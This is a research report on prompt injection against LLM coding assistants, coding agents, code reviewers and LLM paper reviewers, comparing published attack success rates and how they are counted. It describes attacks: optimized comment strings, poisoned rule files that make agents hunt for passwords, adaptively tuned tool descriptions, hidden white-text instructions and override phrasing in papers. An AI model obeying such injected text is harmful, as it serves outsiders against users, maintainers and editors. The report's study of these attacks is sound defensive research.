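# Prompt injection in LLM-based code review and peer review: published attack success rates and why they differ

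## What the attacks are and what a success rate counts

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), in which text from an outsider gets into the model's input and changes what the model does. Programmers now use LLMs to write code and to check proposed code changes for security flaws, and some scientists use them to draft reviews of papers. In each case, the model has to process text by people with a stake in the result. Published success rates for these attacks vary widely. Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, report that their attack on a real code-writing application succeeded 75.92% of the time. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that a short planted instruction could make an LLM reviewer accept up to 100% of papers.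 Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, put misleading comments into flawed code, asked models to find the flaws, and found no statistically significant effect.

### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. The application around the model assembles that sequence by joining the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any material the task needs, such as a web page or a source file, into one text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. If the model complies, it has treated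 part of the data as an instruction.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model will later process, and the text changes what the model does. A job candidate could attack a recruiter's system this way without having access to it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the application. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) is an early paper on the indirect form.

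SQL injection is a similar attack on older software, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterized queries, which pass the user's text to the database as data that is never executed. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because a model has no separate channel for commands and only predicts the next token. Developers label the parts of the input (system instructions, user request, tool output) and train models to rank the labels by authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

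Experiments also suggest that models don't reliably separate instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for this in any of them, and no remedy that made separation reliable while keeping the models useful. Those models are now old. More recently, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on models' internal states to see which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Text in the style of a user's request registered as user text even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was correlated with this confusion, rising from 2% where it was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

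Planted text does not always work. According to *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), the attacker must control some external data, and the planted text must survive whatever the application does to that data before it reaches the model. A file converter or a search step may drop the text. Text that reaches the model may still change nothing, so Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, treat the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as distinct events.

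### Commands and claims

Injected text comes in two main forms. An open command tells the model what to do, such as give a paper a high score or approve a change. A misleading claim asserts something about the material and leaves the model to draw the conclusion the attacker wants. For instance, it might say that the security team has already audited a function, or that a change fixes a vulnerability when it actually introduces one.

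A command works only if the model mistakes data for an instruction, but a claim can work without that mistake. A reviewer is supposed to consider a change's description, and the model errs by giving it too much weight against the code. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, describe this as a framing effect, where presentation overrides substance. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would therefore stop commands but do little to stop claims. Claims are also harder to filter out, because honest developers also write that a query is safe or that a colleague has checked it. Thornton points out that comments are an expected part of source code and that a model cannot verify them.

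Some attacks combine the two forms. For example, a false claim of prior approval can end with a request not to report the flaw. Others fit neither form, such as the strings used by Zeng and colleagues, which mean nothing to a human reader and which an algorithm has tuned to push the model towards a particular output.

### Three tasks and their attackers

A coding assistant that lacks the knowledge to answer a programmer's question may search the web and pass what it finds to the model. An attacker can take advantage of this by posting an answer on a programming forum. In the version that Zeng and colleagues describe, the posted code is correct, so that people rate it highly and assistants are likely to pick it up, and the injected text sits in a code comment beside it. The attacker controls only that post, not the user's wording, the assistant's instructions or the template that joins them.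 The attacker wants the assistant to produce code with a particular flaw, such as a write past the end of a memory buffer, which the attacker can later exploit in the finished program. If the assistant is a coding agent, meaning a model that can also edit files and run commands, the attacker may instead want it to take an action, such as sending a file of passwords to an outside server.

**Reviewing code.** The attacker wants a flaw that already exists to pass review. Thornton's attacker is a malicious insider, or someone who has compromised a contributor's account or a library the project depends on. The attacker can change only the comments in the code, knows that an LLM will inspect the code but not which one, and wants the model to miss a vulnerability it would otherwise report. Alexopoulos and colleagues assume an attacker who submits a pull request, a proposed code change that comes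 with a description and commit messages. The change brings back a known vulnerability by undoing an earlier fix. The description and messages are the injected text, meant to make the code review tool recommend acceptance. Missing a flaw is different from approving a change, because a tool can overlook the vulnerability and still reject the change over something trivial, or mention the vulnerability and approve the change anyway.

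In peer review, the attackers are the people who submit the paper. They control the PDF, including any text hidden from human readers by making it white on white or tiny. They do not control the prompt the reviewer types, so *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) sets direct injection aside for peer review. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) assumes an "honest-but-lazy" reviewer who uploads the PDF to a popular chatbot and copies most of the answer. The attackers do not know which chatbot or wording the reviewer will use, although both are fairly easy to guess. Collu and colleagues also distinguish three motives: getting a favourable review, making the model refuse so that the reviewer has to read the paper, and making the model leave a telltale phrase that proves an LLM wrote the review. Only the first is what people usually mean by cheating, and a success rate for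 planting a telltale phrase does not measure how often a bad paper gets in.

### Four ways to count success

An attack success rate depends on what a study counts as a success in a single trial. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses the common rule, which counts a success whenever the model follows the injected instruction. Gupta and Tembey require the response to comply visibly and materially, so they don't count a response that quotes, translates, warns about or refuses the injected text. A misleading claim contains no instruction to follow, so a study has to count an outcome instead, such as an approval or a missed flaw.

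An outcome as bizarre as an agent mailing a password file to a stranger almost never happens without an attack, so every occurrence is fair evidence that the attack worked. A favourable verdict is weaker evidence, because LLM reviewers routinely accept papers and approve code without any interference. To measure the injected text's effect, a study needs a clean run with the same model, task and material but without that text.

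Suppose a study has clean and attacked results for N items. Let W be the number of items that go the attacker's way in both runs, F the number that go against the attacker in the clean run and flip in the attacker's favour under attack, B the number that backfire (in the attacker's favour when clean, against under attack), and R the number that go against the attacker both times. So N = W + F + B + R, and:

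- Raw attack success rate (raw ASR) = (W + F) / N. This is simply how often the attacker's desired outcome occurs under attack.
- Net change = (W + F) / N − (W + B) / N = (F − B) / N. It is the rate under attack minus the rate in clean runs, in percentage points.
- Flip rate = F / (F + R). Its denominator leaves out every item that already went the attacker's way in the clean run.
- Any-of-k rate = U / N, where U is the number of items on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

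Success rates can differ widely depending on what they count. In an invented example, a code review tool inspects 100 pull requests, each with a real flaw, once unchanged and once with a misleading description. The attacker wants the tool to approve them.

| | Approved under attack | Rejected under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in clean run | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Rejected in clean run | 27 | 33 | 60 |
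| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The raw ASR is 62%. But the tool approved 40 of these flawed changes with no attack, so the net change is 22 percentage points. Of the 60 changes it had rejected, the tool approved 27 under attack, a flip rate of 45%. Now suppose the attacker submits each change four more times with the same description, and 85 of the 100 get through on at least one of the five tries. The any-of-5 rate is then 85%. An author could report any of these four figures as the "attack success rate" for the same tool, attack and log of results.

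The raw rate is the useful figure for a maintainer who wants to know how many flawed changes will get through, whatever the cause. The net change is a better measure of the harm the injected text adds, but it can hide changes that cancel out. An attack that flips 20 items in the attacker's favour and 20 the other way has a net change of zero, even though it altered 40 results. The flip rate works best for a tool that is accurate without an attack. When the clean run already favours the attacker on most items, the flip rate is calculated from the few that remain and varies widely. It also includes noise, since models often answer the same question differently on different days. If the tool in the example approved 6 of its 60 rejected changes on a second clean run, about 6 of the 27 flips could be explained by noise alone.

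The any-of-k rate is the easiest to inflate. If one attempt on an item succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack with p = 0.01 has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. The formula applies to each item separately, and using the average p overestimates the any-of-k rate when p varies between items. In the invented example, five attempts would get 99 changes through if every change had the average p of 0.62. Only 85 get through because p varies and some changes fail almost every time.

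An any-of-k rate also needs a no-attack baseline with the same k. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the older model Llama 2 7B Chat a set of supposedly harmful requests without any attack, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. They add that the field has no standard names for these quantities, and that "Top-1", often used for any-of-k rates, means something else in other papers.

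Of the three figures given at the start, Keuper's 100% and Zeng and colleagues' 75.92% for flawed code are raw acceptance rates, while Thornton's null result refers to the change from clean runs. Subtracting one figure from another would be meaningless even if the tasks were the same.

### How hard the attacker tries, and what the attacker can see

A fixed attack uses the same text however the target responds. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text using feedback from the target or a copy of it. Code review suits adaptive attackers particularly well because many projects publish the configuration of their review tool. An attacker can set up a private copy, submit a change there, read the objections, and rewrite the description until the tool stops objecting. Alexopoulos and colleagues call this a fundamental asymmetry, because the attacker can rehearse without limit while the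 real tool gets a single chance to catch the result. Unless researchers run the final version again, a success on the tenth revision may be partly luck, as with an any-of-10 rate.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate how changing each token of the injected text would raise or lower the probability of the desired output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Adaptive attacks are possible with either. Attackers can also tune a text on an openly available model and then use it against an application whose workings they cannot see, as Zeng and colleagues assume. Chouldechova and colleagues classify this as a transfer attack, as opposed to a direct attack on the target itself. Papers use the access labels differently. Collu and colleagues use "white-box"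 for an attacker who knows which commercial chatbot the reviewer uses and has fitted the text to it without seeing its internals. In this report's terms, that attacker has black-box access.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons why a model resists a fixed attack. The model may correctly treat the injected text as outside material, so rewording the attack should not help. Or it may recognise a familiar attack from its training, so a new phrasing can get past it. They think current defences rely largely on recognising familiar attacks, and cite work in which human testers who kept trying reached success rates near 100% on models with almost perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low success rate for a fixed attack is evidence that the model resists that text and others like it, but only weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can revise the text.

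## Experiments on code generation

Four recent studies of code generation report headline success rates between 84% and 92%. Some of these rates are averages, and others are the top of a range. The studies also used different attacks and counted different events as successes. One counted answers that contained a particular bug, two counted commands that a coding agent ran for the attacker, and one counted completed files with any security weakness.

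### Machine-made strings in correct code

For their attack, HACKODE, Zeng and colleagues collected 35 recent StackOverflow questions that language models could not answer without outside help, along with correct answers that included code. For each answer, they chose a small change that would make the code vulnerable, such as copying one number too many into a buffer. An algorithm then searched for a string that, placed in a comment beside the correct code, would make the model write the vulnerable version.

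The white-box search tries several one-token replacements at each step and keeps the best. It starts with one fixed prompt, then switches to prompts assembled at random from different user wordings, instructions and templates. The search succeeds when the model produces the flaw for each of three random prompts, and otherwise stops after 500 steps. The strings averaged 33 tokens, about 3% of the model's input.

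The search found a working string in 118 of 140 cases (35 questions on each of four models), a success rate of 84.29%. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Zeng and colleagues published.

| Flaw (number of questions) | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | CodeLlama 7B | StarChat2 15B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array indexing (11) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 43 of 44 |
| Buffer overflow (6) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 22 of 24 |
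| Infinite loop (5) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 of 20 |
| Invalid validation (9) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 27 of 36 |
| Incorrect variable (4) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 of 16 |
| All flaws (35) | 27 | 28 | 33 | 30 | 118 of 140 |

Array errors were easy to induce in every model. The rates for some other flaws are based on very few questions. Mistral's 25% for incorrect variables, for example, is one success in four. The two models specialised for code, CodeLlama and StarChat2, had higher rates (94.29% and 85.71%) than the general models Llama 2 and Mistral (77.14% and 80.00%). Zeng and colleagues explain that the general models sometimes answered in prose without writing any code. Such an answer counts as a failed attack but doesn't show that the model resisted it.

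HACKODE places its attack strings in code comments, but the strings contain no instruction or claim that a person could read, so the results are not evidence about readable comments. Comments suit the attack because they can hold almost any characters without breaking the code. When the researchers put the strings in variable names instead, which have to follow strict naming rules, the success rate on Mistral fell from 80% to 11.43%.

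Zeng and colleagues then tried each string on five new prompts with wordings and templates that the search had not used. On average across the four models, the strings worked in 57.97% of single trials. 83.58% of the strings worked in at least one of the five trials, and 37.85% worked in all five. About half of the strings still worked on versions of the models compressed to save memory.

These follow-up rates exclude the questions for which the search failed. The percentages match denominators of 27, 28, 33 and 30, which are the numbers of successes in the table. Counting all 35 questions for each model would lower the single-trial rate from 57.97% to about 49%.

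The same applies to the 75.92% for a real application, an open-source assistant that looks up StackOverflow answers. This is the average of 82.14% with Mistral and 69.70% with CodeLlama, which correspond to 23 of 28 strings and 23 of 33. With each model, the attack worked on 23 of all 35 questions, or 66%. The application ran the same two models for which the researchers had tuned the strings, so the experiment mainly tested the strings on an unfamiliar prompt template. To avoid spreading harmful content, the researchers put the altered answers on local web pages and had the assistant search those, so the rate doesn't include the chance that an assistant finds a planted answer. CodeLlama, the most vulnerable model in the main experiment, had a lower rate than Mistral here because the application's template suited it badly and it often ignored the reference code.

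Zeng and colleagues report no run without the attack string, so we don't know how often these models would introduce the same flaws without it when adapting correct code. The rate is probably low because each trial looks for one specific change, but a small model can make an off-by-one error without being attacked. Zeng and colleagues also did not test larger or closed models.

### Commands in a coding agent's rule files

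An attacker who targets a coding agent can use it to attack the developer's machine directly, rather than to produce flawed code. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested this with rule files, which tell an agent about a project's coding conventions and which developers often download ready-made. The researchers wrote 314 injected texts, each an explicit command to perform an action from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as searching for stored passwords or creating user accounts. They removed words that revealed a hostile purpose and put every request into the same template, so these are fixed attacks.

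The researchers' test system, AIShellJack, opened a software project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, two code editors with built-in agents. It loaded the poisoned rule file, prompted the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and logged the commands the agent ran for up to three minutes. The researchers had set both editors to run commands without approval, and they ran each test once.

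In Cursor's "Auto" mode, which chooses a model for the user, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects. The researchers also compared editors and models on one of these projects, written in TypeScript, where rates ranged from 83.4% for Cursor in Auto mode to 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A coding agent also runs commands for ordinary tasks, such as listing files or installing packages. Across the five projects, Cursor ran at least one command in 75% to 88% of trials. The gap between the rate of running any command and the rate of running the attacker's command was small for Cursor in Auto mode and very large for Copilot, as these results for the TypeScript project show.

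| Editor and model | Any command ran | Counted as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 87.9% | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.2% | 69.1% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.9% | 73.9% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 41.1% |

Copilot with Gemini ran commands in more trials than any other combination but had the lowest attack success rate. In 44.9% of its trials, it ran only commands unrelated to the attack. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues give 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini elsewhere in the paper, and their outcome percentages for Cursor with Claude add up to 103.8%. They also describe the 83.4% at one point as a share of the trials in which a command ran, but their breakdown of outcomes shows that it is a share of all 314 trials.

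The rule for success is lenient. A program compares the commands the agent ran with the one the attacker wanted. It counts an attack as successful if a fifth of the expected tokens match, or if one matching token is not part of routine setup. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and agreed with the program on 99.1% of them. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. If that share held in every setting, the top rate of 84.1% would mean that about 75% of attacks were completed in full.

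This study also had no clean run. That hardly matters for actions such as creating a new user account, which an agent asked to tidy up code would not otherwise do. But agents also look around the system for information at the start of ordinary tasks, so some successes in the "discovery" category, which covers this behavior, might have happened without the injection. Discovery had a success rate of 91.1%, compared with 55.6% for sending data out.

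The agents evidently find and follow rule files even when the user's request doesn't mention them. The original request told the agent to follow the rule file, so the researchers also tested 20 of the injected texts with a reworded request or a different task, neither of which mentioned the file. In these tests, 18 or 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded, compared with 15 for the original request.

The wording of the injected text mattered far more. The standard template gave the attacker's task priority over other work and offered an innocent reason for it. With only the claim of priority, 17 of 20 attacks succeeded, while none succeeded with only the innocent reason. If Liu and colleagues had used only the innocent reason in all 314 texts, they might have reported a success rate near zero for the same product. These are small samples with one run each, but a gap of 17 out of 20 is too large to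 attribute to chance.

Turning off terminal access would not remove the danger. In a variant tested on one of the Python projects, the injected text contained instructions to write the harmful commands into a source file and then run that file. The agent wrote the commands in 277 of 314 trials (88.2%), and a developer who later ran the program would execute them.

### Tool descriptions that work on any request

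A poisoned rule file or web page works only if the agent reads it. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead targets tool descriptions, which the agent always reads. When a coding agent is connected to outside tools, the application puts a description of each one into the model's input so that the model can use the tool when appropriate. An attacker who gets a developer to connect a malicious tool can therefore reach the model on every request, even if the agent never uses the tool.

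This attack is adaptive. A language model writes a tool description, the researchers run the target agent on a few training requests, and another model scores how close the agent came to running the attacker's command. The first model then revises the description using the scores and the agent's answers, for up to 20 rounds. The first model also has the agent's internal prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and tool list. Such prompts have leaked for many products. The attack is still black-box apart from its use of this prompt, though Xie and colleagues liken having the prompt to white-box access.

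Xie and colleagues built simulated versions of five agents (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, Copilot and Trae) from their leaked prompts, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the model. They tested 10 commands on each agent, with 10 user requests per command. The requests came from a collection of general chatbot conversations and were not specifically about code. The average success rate was 70% with two training requests, 82% with four and 87% with eight. A handwritten tool description from earlier work reached 50%. The training and test requests were drawn separately, so the 87% is a single-attempt rate rather than the best of many tries.

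Much of the success depended on the leaked prompts. In the version with two training requests, the average rate fell from 70% to 20% when the attacker did not have the agent's prompt, ranging from 61% on Cline to 1% on Trae and 0% on Windsurf. But an attacker does not need the exact prompt, since the rate was 71% with related prompts that were publicly available, such as an outdated version.

Xie and colleagues then tested the descriptions they had tuned on the simulations on the actual products. These descriptions had an average success rate of 50.4%, with 72% on Trae and 63% on Cursor, while the handwritten description dropped to 2%. The researchers attribute the lower success rates to defences in the products that the simulations lacked and to other differences between the two settings.

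Changing the model behind the simulated agents reduced the rate further, to 40% with GPT-5, 21% with Grok-4 and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the simulated Copilot, the rate fell from 85% to almost zero with all three. These are transfer attacks, using text tuned on Claude 4 Sonnet, so the low rates don't show that the other models would resist text tuned specifically on them.

All these rates for coding agents describe products and models from 2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeats AIShellJack's 41% to 84% range, which comes from the original tests on Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102. It also lists security holes found since those tests, including one in Claude Code that let a poisoned configuration file run code before the developer saw any permission request. This weakens the objection that AIShellJack worked only because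 the researchers had switched approvals off, but it does not show how often injection succeeds against the agents now in use. Comparing a newer agent with the 2025 results would require attacks of similar strength, each attempted only once, as in AIShellJack.

### Obeying an insecure request

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested whether models follow insecure instructions in code comments. They gave ten open-weight models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, 700 unfinished pieces of a Python web application. Each piece included a comment, marked as a task, that told the model to write something insecure. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions contained a security weakness of at least medium severity. On 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments, the same models produced such weaknesses in 1.7% to 5.1% of cases.

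In these trials, though, the models were doing what the user had asked. The user's prompt told the model to complete every part marked with such a comment, and the comments openly described the insecure behaviour. In one example, the comment asks for code that runs whatever program a website visitor names. A good programmer would object to this, but one who wrote the code would be careless or too obedient, not under an outsider's control.

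A model is hijacked when it serves an outsider's purpose instead of the user's. In the HACKODE trials, the user wanted a working answer and got one with a bug that nobody had openly requested. In the AIShellJack trials, the user wanted tidier code and the agent searched for passwords. In Munir and colleagues' trials, by contrast, nothing in the user's request conflicts with the comment.

Munir and colleagues argue that the model cannot tell who wrote a comment, so it would respond in the same way if an attacker had planted it. This is reasonable if a developer imports a file containing a planted task and asks an assistant to finish everything marked in it, but not if the developer asks for something else or the assistant labels imported files as outside material. They say that they did not measure the success rate of a complete attack. Their figures are better read as the rate at which small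 open models carry out insecure specifications without objecting.

The comparison with ordinary tasks also exaggerates the effect of the comments. In every attack item, a visitor's input flows into a sensitive operation such as a database query, whereas the ordinary tasks contain few opportunities for a security flaw. The difference of 74 to 88 percentage points therefore reflects both the insecure comment and the riskier task. A proper clean run would use the same unfinished code with a neutral comment.

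Munir and colleagues give two reasons for not doing this. They had written the ordinary tasks independently and had no matched versions, and their detection software would flag some code whether the comment was secure or insecure, because the weakness is in the surrounding code. The second reason suggests that the rate in a proper clean run could be well above 5%. Until someone measures that rate, these results are weak support for the claim that code generation is easier to attack than flaw detection.

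The result does not seem to depend on one detector. The researchers used five, including one that checks code against handwritten patterns and might have matched the weaknesses requested in the comments. Without it, the rate was still about 62% to 79% for eight of the models and 46% to 54% for the other two. However, the detectors count any weakness of at least medium severity, not only the one requested in the comment.

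Extra training to follow instructions made little difference. Three of the models were tested with and without this training, and the trained version produced vulnerable code slightly less often in each pair (by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 points). All ten models are small and have had little safety training. Munir and colleagues also tried one much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a single example in July 2026. It refused a direct request to write a certain vulnerability, then wrote it when the same request appeared as a task comment in unfinished code. A success rate can't be calculated from one example, but the result suggests that the comment format can get past a refusal that a plain request would trigger.

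### Models trained to write secure code

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three methods for making models write secure code by default still work under attack. SVEN adds a learned prefix to the model's input to steer it towards secure code. SafeCoder trains the model further on examples of secure code. PromSec checks the model's code, repairs it and rewrites the prompt, repeating this until the checker finds no more flaws or the method reaches its limit of rounds. The underlying models, CodeGen, CodeLlama 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were old or small.

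The strongest attack on SVEN and SafeCoder reversed any security advice in the comments, so that an instruction to validate inputs became an instruction not to. Other attacks reworded the comments as a beginner's questions or removed most of the comments. Only some of these attacks are prompt injection in the usual sense, because Tessa and colleagues describe an attacker who queries the service directly, and an honest beginner could easily write the reworded comments.

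The attacks had a limited effect when each method was evaluated as in its original paper. With reversed comments, the share of SVEN's code counted as secure fell by 13.1 percentage points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. PromSec's share rose under every attack, from 88% to as much as 98%.

Reversed comments may disrupt SVEN more than they steer it towards vulnerable code. SVEN also has a prefix, built for testing, that makes the model more likely to write vulnerable code. If the model were following the reversed comments, its code should have become even less secure with this prefix. Instead, the share of secure code rose from 35.2% to 46.3%. Both this prefix and the secure one seem to have less effect when the comments change, which brings their results closer together.

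Tessa and colleagues then gave all three methods the same Python tasks, with tests that check whether the code works and whether it is secure. They compared the test results with those of CodeQL, a program that looks for known vulnerability patterns without running the code.

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL, no attack | Secure according to CodeQL, reversed comments | Passes tests for security and function, no attack | Passes tests for security and function, reversed comments |
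|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.0% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 71.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 99.4% | 13.3% | 3.1% |

The rates of working, secure code were very low before any attack, so an attack could lower them only slightly. SafeCoder's rate fell from 3.0% to 2.8%, a net change so small that it looks like near-perfect resistance. Tessa and colleagues also report a rate for code that passes both the tests and every checker. It is higher than the rate for passing the tests, which is impossible if both rates use the same code and tests, so the test results are safer to use.

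For PromSec, the choice of measure reverses the result. CodeQL rated PromSec's code as slightly more secure under attack, but the share that passed the tests fell by three quarters. The likely reason is that CodeQL looks only for vulnerable patterns, and it finds few of them when the repairs have removed the working parts of the code. The share of code that did not work at all rose from 60.0% to 70.8% under attack.

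## Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Most peer-review studies include a clean run without the injected text, which most of the code-generation studies lacked. Their attacks are also simple, since researchers just write a short text and add it to a set of papers. The results still vary widely, from no measurable effect to acceptance rates rising from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of this variation depends on how generous the model was before the attack and which recommendations the researchers counted as acceptances.

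### Different effects behind the same 100%

Keuper drew 1,000 papers at random from the 2024 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its submissions and reviews. A program converted each PDF to text, and ten models reviewed the papers with the same instructions. The instructions included ICLR's acceptance rate, given as below 25%, and its rating scale, on which 1, 3 and 5 are degrees of rejection and 6, 8 and 10 degrees of acceptance. Keuper counted every rating of 6 or above as an acceptance.

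In the clean run, nothing came before the paper. In the other two conditions, a short text before the paper either praised it and asked for high scores or disparaged it and asked for low ones. The table shows the share of ratings that counted as acceptances, and the last column shows how often a model gave a rating that is not on the scale, such as a 4.

| Model | Clean run | Praising text | Disparaging text | Net change with praising text | Invalid ratings |
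|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | +46 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | +15 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | +6 | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | +5 | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | +1 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | +1 | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | +1 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | +3 | 56% |
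| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | +2 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | −1 | 70% |

The first five models accepted nearly every paper with the praising text and none with the disparaging text, but how much the praising text helps an author varies widely among them. It raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate by 46 points. It could add at most 6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had already accepted 94% of the papers. If a model accepts a share c of papers in the clean run, no attack can raise its acceptance rate by more than 1 − c. The flip rate is 100% for both models despite this difference, because each accepted every paper it had previously rejected, which was 46 in 100 for GPT-5-mini and 6 in 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the human reviewers' initial ratings of the same papers, 43% were acceptances, which makes GPT-5-mini the closest to them of the seven models that accepted most papers.

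The disparaging text gives a better idea of how much control the injected text had, because a generous model has plenty of room to fall. It dropped Mistral Medium from 99% to 0%, so the one-point rise from the praising text reflects a lack of room rather than resistance. Ministral 8B did resist to some degree, since the praising text raised it by only one point out of a possible 11 and the disparaging text lowered it only to 42%.

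In this experiment, Keuper placed the injected text at the start of the user's message, directly before the converted paper, rather than hiding it in the PDFs. A separate test showed that some PDF readers pass on hidden text placed before a paper's title, in which case the model would receive much the same sequence. But the user's message contained nothing else, so a model could reasonably have taken the text for a remark by the reviewer. An application that labels an uploaded file as outside material helps the model tell the two apart. The 100% figures therefore measure success when the text has already reached the model and is in a position that favours the attack.

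The added text changed the models' judgement more than their description of the paper. Keuper used embeddings to measure how far parts of each review were in meaning from the human reviews. The added text barely changed this distance for the summaries, but it did change it for the lists of strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer who only checked that the summary matched the paper would probably notice nothing wrong.

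### Models that seemed immune

DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 hardly reacted to either text, but they also failed to follow Keuper's own instructions, so this result isn't evidence of a defence. More than half of their ratings were invalid, and their summaries were very different from human reviewers' summaries. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. He adds that a careless reviewer would have little use for these three models anyway, since their ratings don't fit the conference's form.

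The other models support this explanation only in part. The disparaging text cut the acceptance rate to 0% for exactly the five models that always kept to the rating scale. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave invalid ratings as often as Llama 3.1, and the disparaging text still halved its acceptance rate. The three unresponsive models were also open models that Keuper ran locally, while the Gemini, GPT and Mistral models ran on their developers' services. A difference in setup, such as an input length limit that cut off the start of the message, could have caused both the invalid ratings and the lack of reaction.

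Their low acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. Only 30% of DeepSeek-R1's ratings were valid, so if invalid ratings count as rejections, its 6% acceptance rate means that 20% of its valid ratings were acceptances. But Flash-Lite's 98% acceptance rate rules out this way of counting, because only 44% of its ratings were valid. Keuper must have either left out the invalid ratings or counted some of them, such as a 7, as acceptances. Either way, these results are poor evidence that some LLM reviewers are strict or safe.

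### Texts that failed and texts that worked on GPT-4o

Collu and colleagues first tested a text that a real author had hidden in a preprint. It told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, write a positive review and leave out anything negative. The researchers added it in white at the end of two papers that ICLR had rejected, then had GPT-4o review each paper five times with the text and five times without it, giving a rating from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and all the reviews still listed weaknesses. When the researchers asked, GPT-4o confirmed that there was a hidden instruction, which showed that the text had reached the model.

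They then wrote two texts of their own. In one, they presented acceptance as the user's preference and asked for top scores. In the other, they gave the model the role of a reviewer who wants to accept the paper. Both texts began with an imitation of the markers that chat software uses to label a user's message. They placed these texts in tiny white type on the first page of 26 rejected papers and requested reviews with four prompts that researchers at four universities had written for the study. They repeated each request ten times, entering everything by hand in ChatGPT.

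Without an attack, the 1,040 reviews had an average rating of 7.93. The first text raised this to 9.79, with a 10 in 80% of reviews and a 9 in the rest. The second raised it to 9.01, with a 9 in 97% of reviews. The wording of the reviewer prompt made little difference. With the first text, the average ranged from 9.66 to 9.92 across the four prompts. The increases were smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers tested with two of the papers.

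By Keuper's measure, these attacks would look almost useless, because the acceptance rate would have been close to 100% before and after. An 8 on ICLR's scale means "accept", and with a standard deviation of 0.68, nearly all the clean ratings must have been at least 6. Yet the attack achieved 90% of the increase that the rating scale allowed. That increase makes no difference to an editor who only wants a yes or no, but it could decide the outcome at a conference that ranks papers and has a limited number of places.

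The failure of the preprint text needs a different explanation. GPT-4o had two points of room on these papers, and the researchers' own texts used most of it. Nor was the first test simply too small. In a later one, Collu and colleagues tried all five of the texts that an earlier study had found in preprints, using the same two papers, all four prompts and ten repetitions, and found no measurable effect (p = 0.83). (With a sixth text, described below, this design should have produced 480 reviews, but they give the total as 240.)

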